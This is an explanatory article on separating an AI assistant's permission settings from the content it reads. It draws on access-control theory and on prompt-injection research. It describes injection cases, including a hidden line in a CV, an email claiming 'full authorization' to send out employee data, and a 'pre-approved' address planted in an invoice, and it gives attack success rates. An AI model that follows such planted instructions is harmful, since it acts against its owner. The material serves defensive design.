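# Owner-controlled permissions for AI assistants: separating the power to change settings from the content an assistant reads

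## What an assistant reads, what it may do, and who decides

An AI assistant is a software product, built around a language model, that works with the accounts of one person, its owner. It reads email, documents and web pages for the owner, and can send messages, change files or book travel. Much of what it reads comes from other people, and anyone who knows the owner's email address can send it text to read. Owner-controlled permissions let only the owner widen what the assistant may do, within any limits set by an administrator, such as an employer's IT department. The assistant can use information from a stranger's email, but nothing written in that email can give it new permissions.

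Owner-controlled permissions come from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. They are routine for ordinary programs but harder for an assistant, because the model receives its owner's instructions and strangers' text in the same form.

### From a request to an action

A language model only takes in text and produces text. To let it take actions such as sending an email, developers put an ordinary program around it, the host software, which stores the settings and the credentials for the owner's accounts and gives the model a list of tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which developers specify which operations exist and what their inputs look like. The model determines when to request an operation, but it "never runs anything on its own".

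Mara keeps the accounts of a small firm and asks her assistant to pass on the week's invoices to whoever should have them. The host software combines the developer's instructions, any preferences Mara has saved, descriptions of the tools, and her request into one text, which it sends to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, to search the inbox. The host software runs the search, adds the emails it found to the text, and sends it all back to the model, so Mara's request and her suppliers' words are now in the same text. The model's next reply may be a tool call to send a message. The loop continues until the model replies in plain words instead of calling another tool.

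The model can only request actions, so something else has to decide whether to allow them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of thirty design decisions drawn largely from building one such host program, treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". In Joshi's system, authority comes from the user, whose typed messages are marked as carrying it. Web pages, tool results, project files, extensions, text from other AI agents and anything that starts work while nobody is watching all count as data until the permission layer rules on them. The model's own output is treated the same way, because a model that has just read a hostile email may repeat what the email asked for, and that request deserves no more trust than the email itself.

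The host software decides by consulting the policy, which is the full set of permissions and prohibitions in force at that moment. A permission is a rule that allows a stated operation on a stated resource, with any conditions. For instance, a permission might allow the assistant to send invoices to the bookkeeper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that having a tool is separate from having permission to use it. Mara's assistant has a tool that can send mail to any address, but the assistant isn't necessarily allowed to send mail to all of them.

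### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is any text or data that someone other than the owner or administrator could have written or altered. Prompt injection is text in such content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its owner. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

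SQL injection is a similar problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, for example, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the values separately (a parameterised query), so that the database engine cannot interpret a value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place to apply the same fix. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and a token from Mara goes through the same calculation as a token from a supplier.

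Host software labels parts of the text by source, such as the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those labels matter inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "own reasoning". They scored 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's. The scores depended on how the text sounded, and the labels had little effect. This test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. The confusion also predicted whether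 attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, which helps but doesn't create a boundary. Whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart is an open question, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists it as a research challenge with the qualifier "if attainable".

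OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of a real attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but partway through, the sender claims that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and tells it to submit an employee's details to a system the sender names. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's email. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but acknowledges that filters rarely catch fully developed attacks like this one, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its remedy is to limit what a deceived assistant can do.

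The lie in that email was about authority. The host software can check a claim of authority, provided the sender cannot write to the record of who granted which permissions.

### Control plane and data plane

Telephone engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In the 1960s, a caller could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried commands and voices on the same line and treated the tone as a command. A phone hacker named John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. AT&T could not remove the flaw by changing the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed it by moving commands to a separate channel, so a caller's tones no longer worked as commands.

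*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares prompt injection to the fault that once let people control the telephone network by whistling into a phone. Both systems carry commands and data on the same channel. Phone companies fixed the fault with Signaling System 7, which moved the commands to a separate channel. Bruce Schneier argues that language models can't be repaired this way, because most of their value comes from letting what they read affect what they do. Even if he is right, the permissions policy can be kept outside the model's text. Host software can store it, read it and accept changes to it over a separate path, which makes the model's inability to tell commands from data matter much less.

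Network engineers call the two paths the control plane and the data plane. In *The Road to SDN*, a history of programmable networks, Feamster, Rexford and Zegura define the control plane as the part that decides how to handle traffic, and the data plane as the part that forwards traffic according to those decisions. The engineers who separated the two in the early 2000s mostly wanted networks that were easier to manage, because routers of the time bundled both together and operators struggled to predict or debug what their networks would do. Feamster and colleagues also describe a 1990s research programme that took the opposite approach, in which packets carried code for the machines along their route to execute. An assistant that takes its permissions from the mail it reads works in the same way, though nobody chose that design.

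The terms have since shifted in meaning. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a terminology document for network researchers, assign configuration to a third, "management" plane, and by that definition a permission setting belongs there. Cloud companies use the terms more loosely. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* uses "control plane" for the administrative interface through which customers create, change and delete their resources, which is close to the sense that matters for assistants. Pupneja, in *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, applies the terms to assistants built into web browsers and argues that current systems mix the two planes, so a web page can steer what the assistant does.

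For an assistant, the control plane is the channel and software for reading and changing the policy, such as a settings page that only Mara can open. The data plane is the channel through which the assistant receives and handles the content it works on, such as Mara's inbox.

### Three recipients and a fourth

Suppose Mara has used that settings page to let her assistant write to her bookkeeper, her business partner and the firm's tax adviser. A supplier then emails an invoice and writes below the total that a fourth address is "pre-approved" and should be copied on all invoices.

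The email could affect the assistant's next action in two ways. The invoice raises a question about sales tax, which makes the tax adviser the sensible recipient. This helps the assistant choose among three actions Mara has already allowed, and it would be of little help with her mail if it couldn't use the content this way. The line about the fourth address would add another action to that list. Zhou and Zhang define a grant as the part of the user's authority that an agent receives for a task. They call the first case resolving a choice within a grant and the second expanding the grant. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the contact the user's grant covers, while a retrieved document asks the agent to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the grant doesn't cover Bob.

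"Pre-approved" describes a decision that was Mara's to make, so the host software can check whether she made it without judging the supplier's honesty. The fourth address could belong to the supplier's own accounts department, and a clerk there may sincerely believe that somebody cleared it. *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions as they run, records an issuer for every piece of authority. An issuer taken from a web page or a tool's output is invalid, since "untrusted resources cannot mint authority". Looking up who granted permission is far easier than detecting lies, the task at which filters fail.

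If Mara wants the fourth address to receive something, she can give an approval or make an amendment. An approval permits one exact action, such as copying this invoice to that address today, and leaves the list at three addresses. An amendment changes the policy to allow more than before, in this case by adding the address to the list. Zhou and Zhang use "approval" for both, but the difference matters a lot to an owner who meant to say yes only once.

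The thesis under test is that content may resolve a choice but may never expand what is permitted. Let *P* be the set of actions Mara permits, and let *a*(*x*) be the action the model proposes after reading content *x*. The host software carries out *a*(*x*) only if it is in *P*. The supplier can influence *a* to any extent, but *P* does not depend on *x*.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove a version of this under the heading "Data cannot widen authority". Their host software works out every effect a tool call could have and compares those effects with the granted set. Content can change the call, for example by swapping one address for another, but the software checks the changed call, so only effects already in the granted set get through. The proof is short because it relies on three assumptions: the grant must arrive over a channel that content cannot forge,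 the list of a call's possible effects must be complete, and every effect must pass through the check, which is the job of a component called a reference monitor. Wei and Xiong specify this model but do not measure it in use.

How much the result protects an owner also depends on how precise the permission is. If Mara's setting had been "may send mail", *P* would have included the fourth address from the start. The theorem would still hold, but it would not protect her from mail being sent to that address.

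The permissive half of the thesis needs care. Wei and Xiong note that even under the tightest grant, content can affect which of the permitted actions happen, how often, in what order, and whether the task gets finished. A hostile supplier might get the assistant to send Mara's partner the same invoice nine times, or to send a confidential one to the tax adviser instead of the bookkeeper. The supplier would not have to write anything that looks like an order, because an agent has to read data in order to decide, and slanted data can lead it to a bad decision. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection.

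Both pairs of researchers therefore restrict which content may determine a choice. Wei and Xiong give each source one of three roles based on where the text came from, never on what it contains. Data may inform the work, evidence may settle a choice the grant left open, and authority may amend the grant. Mara's address book could count as evidence of who her tax adviser is, while a supplier's email would be data. A source needs a role even if it can only give short answers. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks some source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Even that one-word answer can cause confidential files to be released.

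"Never" is harder to apply when an owner ties a permission to something that changes. Zhou and Zhang allow a workflow to authorise adaptation in advance, for instance by accepting instructions from a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. Mara might likewise permit invoices to "anyone on our client list". A new entry on that list then gives the assistant a new recipient without any change to her settings. This still counts as resolving a choice, since she set the rule beforehand. But whoever can edit the client list now decides whom her assistant may write to, and if a supplier can get an address onto it, the assistant may send invoices to that fourth recipient.

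## Access-control principles behind the separation

If Mara's permissions refer to a client list, checking them also means checking who can edit that list. Operating-system designers met this problem in the 1960s, when many people began to share one computer. In *Dynamic protection structures* (1969), Butler Lampson used the term "meta-theory" of protection for the question of how to protect the information that specifies who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), illustrate it with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could get at file X, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara may change that list, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on.

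For an assistant, that chain of questions should always end with the owner or the administrator. Most of the theory needed to check this is about fifty years old.

### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes all of a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject, which is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column is an object, which is anything that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what that row's subject may do to that column's object, and an empty cell means no access.

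Most entries, such as "read" and "write", have no special meaning to the protection system, but "owner" does. A subject with owner access to a file can add any right to any cell in that file's column, for itself or anyone else. A subject without owner access can pass on a right it holds only if the right carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson included the flag because without it a half-tested program could freely give away access to other people's files.

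A program that Mara starts on an ordinary computer usually runs with all of her rights, which would put her assistant in her own row. Lampson observed that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs, and an assistant that reads strangers' mail needs a row to itself. Mara's matrix might look like this:

| | Inbox | Invoice files | Outgoing mail | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
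| Mara | read, delete | read, write | send to anyone | owner |
| Assistant | read | read | send to bookkeeper, partner or tax adviser | *must stay empty* |
| Supplier | deliver | | | |

The last column is the policy itself, treated as another object. In Lampson's scheme every object has its own owner, so an assistant that owned the outgoing mail could add a fourth recipient without changing the policy column. Mara's matrix avoids this by putting "owner" in only one cell and no copy flags in the assistant's row. A subject then needs an entry in the policy column to add a right anywhere in the table.

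The supplier's policy cell is also empty, but that alone would help little. The supplier can send mail to the inbox, the assistant reads the inbox, and the model may follow instructions it finds there. If the assistant could change the policy, the supplier could often get it changed. Letting the assistant read the policy would not create this problem and could help it explain a refusal, but the assistant must never have the right to change the policy.

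Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same arrangement in hardware. A register in the processor holds the limits of the memory that a program may use. The register would protect nothing if any program could load it with any value, so the processor lets only the supervisor, the most privileged part of the operating system, load it. The supervisor also keeps its table of limits in memory that other programs can't reach.

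### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about a program that used its own rights on behalf of someone who lacked them. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, provided a compiler, a program that translates source code. Customers could run it and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. To let it save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

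The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy's company first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and proves the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

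An assistant is a deputy of this kind. It acts with Mara's rights to her mail account, and the supplier provides a name, in this case the fourth address. In a capability design, the host software would give the model three tickets, one for each recipient, and the send tool would accept a ticket instead of an address. The supplier could still write any address in an email, but the assistant couldn't send to it because the supplier can't create a ticket.

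The billing file also has a counterpart in the host software's permission settings. If these are kept in the folder where the assistant saves its notes, permission to save notes may also let the assistant change the settings.

### Integrity levels

A supplier's words could also reach the policy indirectly, if the assistant copied them into a note and a second program later built settings from it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, deals with such chains. It gives every subject and object an integrity level. An object's level depends on how much damage sabotage of its contents could do. The report's strict integrity policy, now better known as the Biba model, lets a subject modify only objects at or below its own level and read only objects at or above it.

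Suppose a program *s* reads one object, *o*₁, and then modifies another, *o*₂. The reading rule means that the program's level is no higher than that of *o*₁. The writing rule means that the level of *o*₂ is no higher than the program's. Together they give

level(*o*₂) ≤ level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*₁)

and the same holds for every further step. Content can therefore never end up in an object with a higher level than the one it came from. If email is at the bottom and the policy is at the top, no chain of programs can carry a supplier's sentence into the policy.

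The strict rules would be expensive for the assistant itself. To read strangers' email it would have to sit at the email's level, where it could not modify anything more important, such as Mara's ledger. The report also describes two looser policies:

- Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest object it has read. MITRE calls the resulting behaviour "disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of its own work and can recover only by restarting. An assistant would be in that position after the first email of the day.
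- Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a subject may read anything, but it still can't modify objects above its level. Each program is responsible for checking what it reads.

All three policies would prevent an assistant that starts at a lower level than the permissions policy from modifying it directly. The ring policy still allows the indirect route, because a settings program at the top level could read the assistant's note and act on it. It makes sense to apply the strict rules to the settings program, which doesn't need to read anything written by strangers, and to give the assistant more freedom.

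The report also treats calling another program as a form of modification, and its strict policy forbids calls to a program at a higher level. This would rule out a "change settings" tool for the assistant, but also most useful tools, because the host software that runs them has a higher level than the model. Multics, the operating system MITRE's work was for, allowed calls to more privileged programs only at designated entry points called gates. An assistant's tools are similar to gates, and none of them should let it change the policy that sets its permissions.

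### Discretionary and mandatory control

MITRE distinguishes discretionary control, under which users can redefine the protection of an object while it is in use, from mandatory control, under which they can't because someone outside the system has fixed the rule.

Mara's own settings are discretionary, since she can add a recipient whenever she likes. An administrator's limits are mandatory for her. If *L* is the set of actions within the administrator's limits and *M* is the set that Mara permits, then the policy in force contains only the actions in both:

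*P* = *L* ∩ *M*

All of *P* should be mandatory for the assistant. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, compares its top policy layer to mandatory access control because neither the agent nor the user can change it.

Discretionary control becomes weak when too many people can change the rules. In Multics, anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to everything beneath it, regardless of the access lists on individual files. MITRE concluded that such lists offered limited protection where users came and went quickly and shared a lot of data. Mara's policy is less vulnerable because only she and the administrator should be able to change it.

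### The reference monitor

A matrix protects a system only if some component checks actions against it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, called this component a reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

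The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the check failed the requirement that the system always invoke it. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to verify, because the operating system and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

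A language model would make a poor reference monitor because the email it reads can change its decisions, and nobody can analyse its billions of parameters completely. The monitor has to be ordinary software outside the model. Testing the model against attackers is useful, but it can't replace a complete analysis. By 1972, every team known to have tried to break into a system had succeeded, but Anderson noted that a failed attempt would still leave the system's security unknown.

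Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms and described them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four apply directly to an assistant's permissions.

*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also means being careful about reusing the results of earlier checks. If Mara removes the tax adviser from her list at noon, the software must not rely on an approval it stored at eleven to let a message out at one.

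*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is refused unless a rule permits it. Mara doesn't need a rule against the fourth address, or any other address she has never heard of. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an error in a rule that grants access usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon notice, while an error in a rule that denies access usually lets something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

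*Least privilege* gives each program only the rights it needs for its job, which limits the damage from an accident or error. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one holder is not enough. For instance, the assistant might be allowed to prepare a payment but need Mara's approval to send it.

Smith (2012) judged in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is unfortunate because a rule has no effect on actions that the system doesn't check.

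Complete mediation also depends on knowing where each request came from. Lampson imagined a system in which programs communicate only by messages, and the system adds the sender's number to the front of each one. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot alter the first number. A program's number doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help another program impersonate it.

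The supplier's claim that an address is "pre-approved" is in the part of the message that the sender writes. Host software can record outside the model that the text came from the inbox. Because it is kept there, the record is reliable even though Ye and colleagues found in experiments that source labels have little effect inside the model.

### The separation as a formula

The thesis in its first form, that the permitted set *P* does not depend on the content *x*, described a single moment. Mara's policy changes over time, so a fuller statement has to cover how one policy leads to the next. Let *P*₀ be the policy at the start, and let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be the changes that the owner or administrator makes through the control plane, in order. Then

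*P*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ₙ, *u*ₙ₊₁)

where *F* is the host software's fixed procedure for applying a change. The next policy depends on the present policy and on an owner or administrator event, and on nothing else.

Suppose the same week happens twice, once with the line about a "pre-approved" address in the supplier's invoice and once without it. In both weeks, Mara's only change is to remove the tax adviser on Wednesday. The two weeks start with the same policy and *F* receives the same change, so they end with the same policy. If Mara made more changes, the same reasoning would apply to each, so two runs that differ only in untrusted content have the same policy history.

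The assistant's actions can still differ, because content may influence which permitted action it chooses. In the first week it might also try to write to the fourth address and be refused.

Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, traces the tradition to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. Noninterference usually means that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Here, untrusted content replaces the secret inputs, and the policy history replaces the public outputs. As *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) explains, a violation is a pair of runs with the same permitted inputs but different outputs. Developers can look for violations by replaying the same owner events with different email and comparing the resulting policies. *Trident* includes a guarantee of this form for the policies its model writes.

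An important limit of the formula is that it treats Mara's changes as fixed, though in practice she may make a change because of something the assistant showed her. If a supplier's email persuades her to add the fourth address, the formula is still satisfied. *PerMIT* has the same limit. One of its theorems treats everything the user saw and decided as fixed, and does not guarantee resistance to manipulation through what appears on the screen.

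For the formula to protect Mara, any outside data her permissions refer to, such as the client list, must also count as part of the policy, so that only she or the administrator can change it.

The formula is stricter than it needs to be, because it prevents untrusted content from narrowing the policy as well as widening it. For example, it rules out host software that suspends outgoing mail whenever it detects a suspicious attachment. A designer who wants to allow this can replace "=" with "⊆", so that the next policy may permit less than *F* gives but never more. The drawback is that a stranger could then stop Mara's outgoing mail by sending her a suspicious attachment.

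### Whether a right can leak

Even if every change follows the rules, a series of changes might give someone a right that nobody intended them to have. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines whether this can be predicted. In its model, programs change the access matrix through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it can enter or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command for sharing a file tests whether one subject owns the file, then enters "read" in another subject's cell. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak.

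Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They showed how to represent the tape as an access matrix:

- Each subject is one square of the tape.
- The symbol on a square is a right that the subject has over itself.
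- Ownership links each square to the next.
- Each move of the machine is a command.

In this system, one particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. A general method for detecting leaks could therefore be used to determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

The theorem doesn't rule out algorithms that decide safety for particular kinds of system. Harrison and colleagues gave one for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they thought such systems unrealistic. (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in a proof about this case.) If no command can create subjects or objects, safety is decidable, but deciding it probably takes exponential time. In the same year as the theorem, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented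 a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, as Matt Bishop recounts in *Foundational Results*, a chapter of his computer security textbook.

The question is even easier for a system like Mara's. Mara can give rights away, so every system would count as unsafe if the test included her. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing such "reliable" subjects from the matrix before testing it. Here those are Mara and the administrator, which leaves the assistant, the supplier and any other untrusted subjects.

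If every command that enters a right first tests for "owner" in the policy column, the remaining subjects can't add a right, because none of them has that entry. Their first command can only leave the matrix unchanged or remove something, so the second can't add a right either, and neither can any later one. No sequence of commands, however long, can therefore leak a right. A reviewer can confirm this by checking only that every command that enters a right includes the test, and that no untrusted subject has "owner" in the policy column.

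When the assistant creates a draft and receives rights over it, this technically adds to the matrix. The addition is safe as long as those rights apply only to the new draft and give no access to the policy or anything else that already existed. A real system also needs to identify who issued each command, which the formal model doesn't record. Without something like Lampson's unforgeable sender number, the assistant could issue a command in Mara's name and pass the ownership test.

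### Applying the theory to assistants

Most of this theory was written for programs whose possible steps were fixed in their code. An assistant instead chooses its steps as it reads text that a stranger may have written.

The reference monitor still works well despite this difference. Anderson's panel assumed that a malicious user could write and run any program, so its design did not rely on programs behaving well. A model under the influence of a hostile email is no harder to contain than a program written by a hostile user, provided every action goes through the monitor. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, is similarly designed to block forbidden tool calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The formula and the argument about leaks also still hold, because neither depends on how the assistant chooses its actions.

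Hardy's solution is harder to apply to a model. The compiler's programmers knew which part of the code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could give each part the right ticket. A model has no such division, so a single tool call may result from Mara's request, the supplier's email, or both. Tickets can still limit the assistant to three recipients, but they don't show whose wishes it is following when it picks one.

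Biba's approach assumes that somebody has already shown that a program works properly, so the remaining task is to stop others from corrupting it. Nobody can yet show this for a language model, and an email can change what the model does without altering its code. These are good reasons to give the assistant a low integrity level, however reputable its developer.

Least privilege is the hardest principle to apply in everyday use, because it depends on knowing what a job requires. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when its user grants it permissions, and that different ways of reaching the same goal may need different permissions. An assistant preparing a report could process the records on the owner's computer or send them to an online service. Permission to process the records locally doesn't cover sending them to the service, because that discloses them to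 another company.

Mara faces the same problem when she asks her assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox. If the assistant learns from an email that the firm has a new auditor who needs an invoice, her list of three recipients will be too short. But a permission broad enough to cover any such surprise would also cover the supplier's fourth address.

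## Why a rule in the prompt is not a permission

Unlike a fixed list of recipients, a written rule can cover people nobody listed, such as a new auditor, and it needs no new software. Mara could tell her assistant to send invoices to whoever the firm's work requires and to ignore any claims in emails about who is approved. Developers write similar rules in the system prompt, the instructions that the host software puts at the start of the text it sends to the model. If models always followed such rules, owners would have little use for a separate policy.

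Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies against relying on rules in the prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises their guidance using the example of an agent whose system prompt tells it to show each user only the records that user may see. Anyone who persuades the agent to ignore the rule gets the other records too. Rittenhouse and Johnson would limit the database query to the user's access rights, so that the model never receives those records. "The model is never the control," they write. That is a strong claim, given how much work developers have put into teaching models whose instructions to follow.

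### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Models at the time often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from a stranger. The researchers ranked the system prompt first, the user's messages second and text from tools last, then trained a model on two kinds of artificial example.

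For examples in which the instructions agreed, the researchers split a request such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. In other examples, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as a conflict.

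For Mara's assistant, a training example might contain the supplier's invoice with the line about a "pre-approved" address. The target would be the model's response to the same invoice without that line. This makes noninterference a training goal. Training brings the model's responses closer to the targets on average across the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee that they will match for every email a stranger could write.

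In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method improved resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks. However, the trained model also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Since 2025, quoted text, file attachments and tool results have had no authority by default under the Spec, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give them authority, for instance by asking the assistant to follow the steps in an attached file.

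Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) takes the same approach to documents, search results and tool results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them directly. Under the constitution, if another AI agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. By the same reasoning, the supplier's "pre-approved" is at most a report that Mara approved.

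These rules are very close to the principle that content may inform a choice but may not expand what is permitted. However, the model has to apply them itself, while reading text that may have been written to mislead it. It also has to separate information from instruction when a single sentence contains both. For example, "Please pay into our new account" contains both the information that the supplier has a new account and a request to pay into it.

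### Marking outside text

Host software can help the model by marking which text came from outside. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and can message through apps such as WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the host software puts outside text between markers that label it as external and untrusted, and usually adds a longer security notice.

OpenClaw also removes forged role tokens from text before it reaches the model. Role tokens are special tokens that mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Some software for running models on one's own hardware converts the written form of a special token into the real one, even in the middle of a web page, so a stranger could make part of an email look like a system prompt. OpenClaw deletes the written forms that common model families use. OpenAI and Anthropic clean the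 requests sent to their own servers.

Deleting role tokens works the same way however persuasive the email is, but it stops only this one trick. Boundary markers work only if the model follows them, and in experiments by Ye and colleagues, source labels had little effect inside the models studied. OpenClaw calls guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance" and leaves hard enforcement to other parts of the host software, such as its tool policy and lists of who may message the assistant.

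The project also applies this view to bug reports, so it doesn't count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past the policy, the authentication or the sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands). This is reasonable when the policy is strict. But by default OpenClaw lets the assistant run commands on its owner's computer without asking, and the sandbox is optional. An owner who keeps those defaults relies heavily on the model's judgement.

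### How often attacks succeed

The results of prompt-injection tests depend heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many attempts they had. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker redesigns for each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

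Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The company ran public competitions to attack leading models and kept 1,804 attacks that also worked on other models. The benchmark uses these attacks in 37 scenarios, and an attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% with ten attempts and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

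The success rate also varied by type of task. At fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it used tools. Mara's assistant searches and sends mail through tools, so it belongs to the last group.

Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's dedicated safeguards against prompt injection. Anthropic's general misuse filters were on, and they sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch made little difference, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those runs and 0.07% of the rest.

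The true attack success rate may be above zero even when a test measures 0.0%. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

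Other developers' models also still fail some tests. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in content the model reads. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different tests, so these scores don't show which company's model is safer. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems especially hard to attack. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attack on that model has succeeded.

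### From one email to many

A low rate per attempt can still add up. Suppose each hostile email has probability *p* of getting the model to do what it asks, and that each email succeeds or fails independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* hostile emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses two values of *p*. The first is Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate. The second is GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on indirect attacks, assuming its score also counts single attempts.

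| Hostile emails | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 2.87% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 94.6% |
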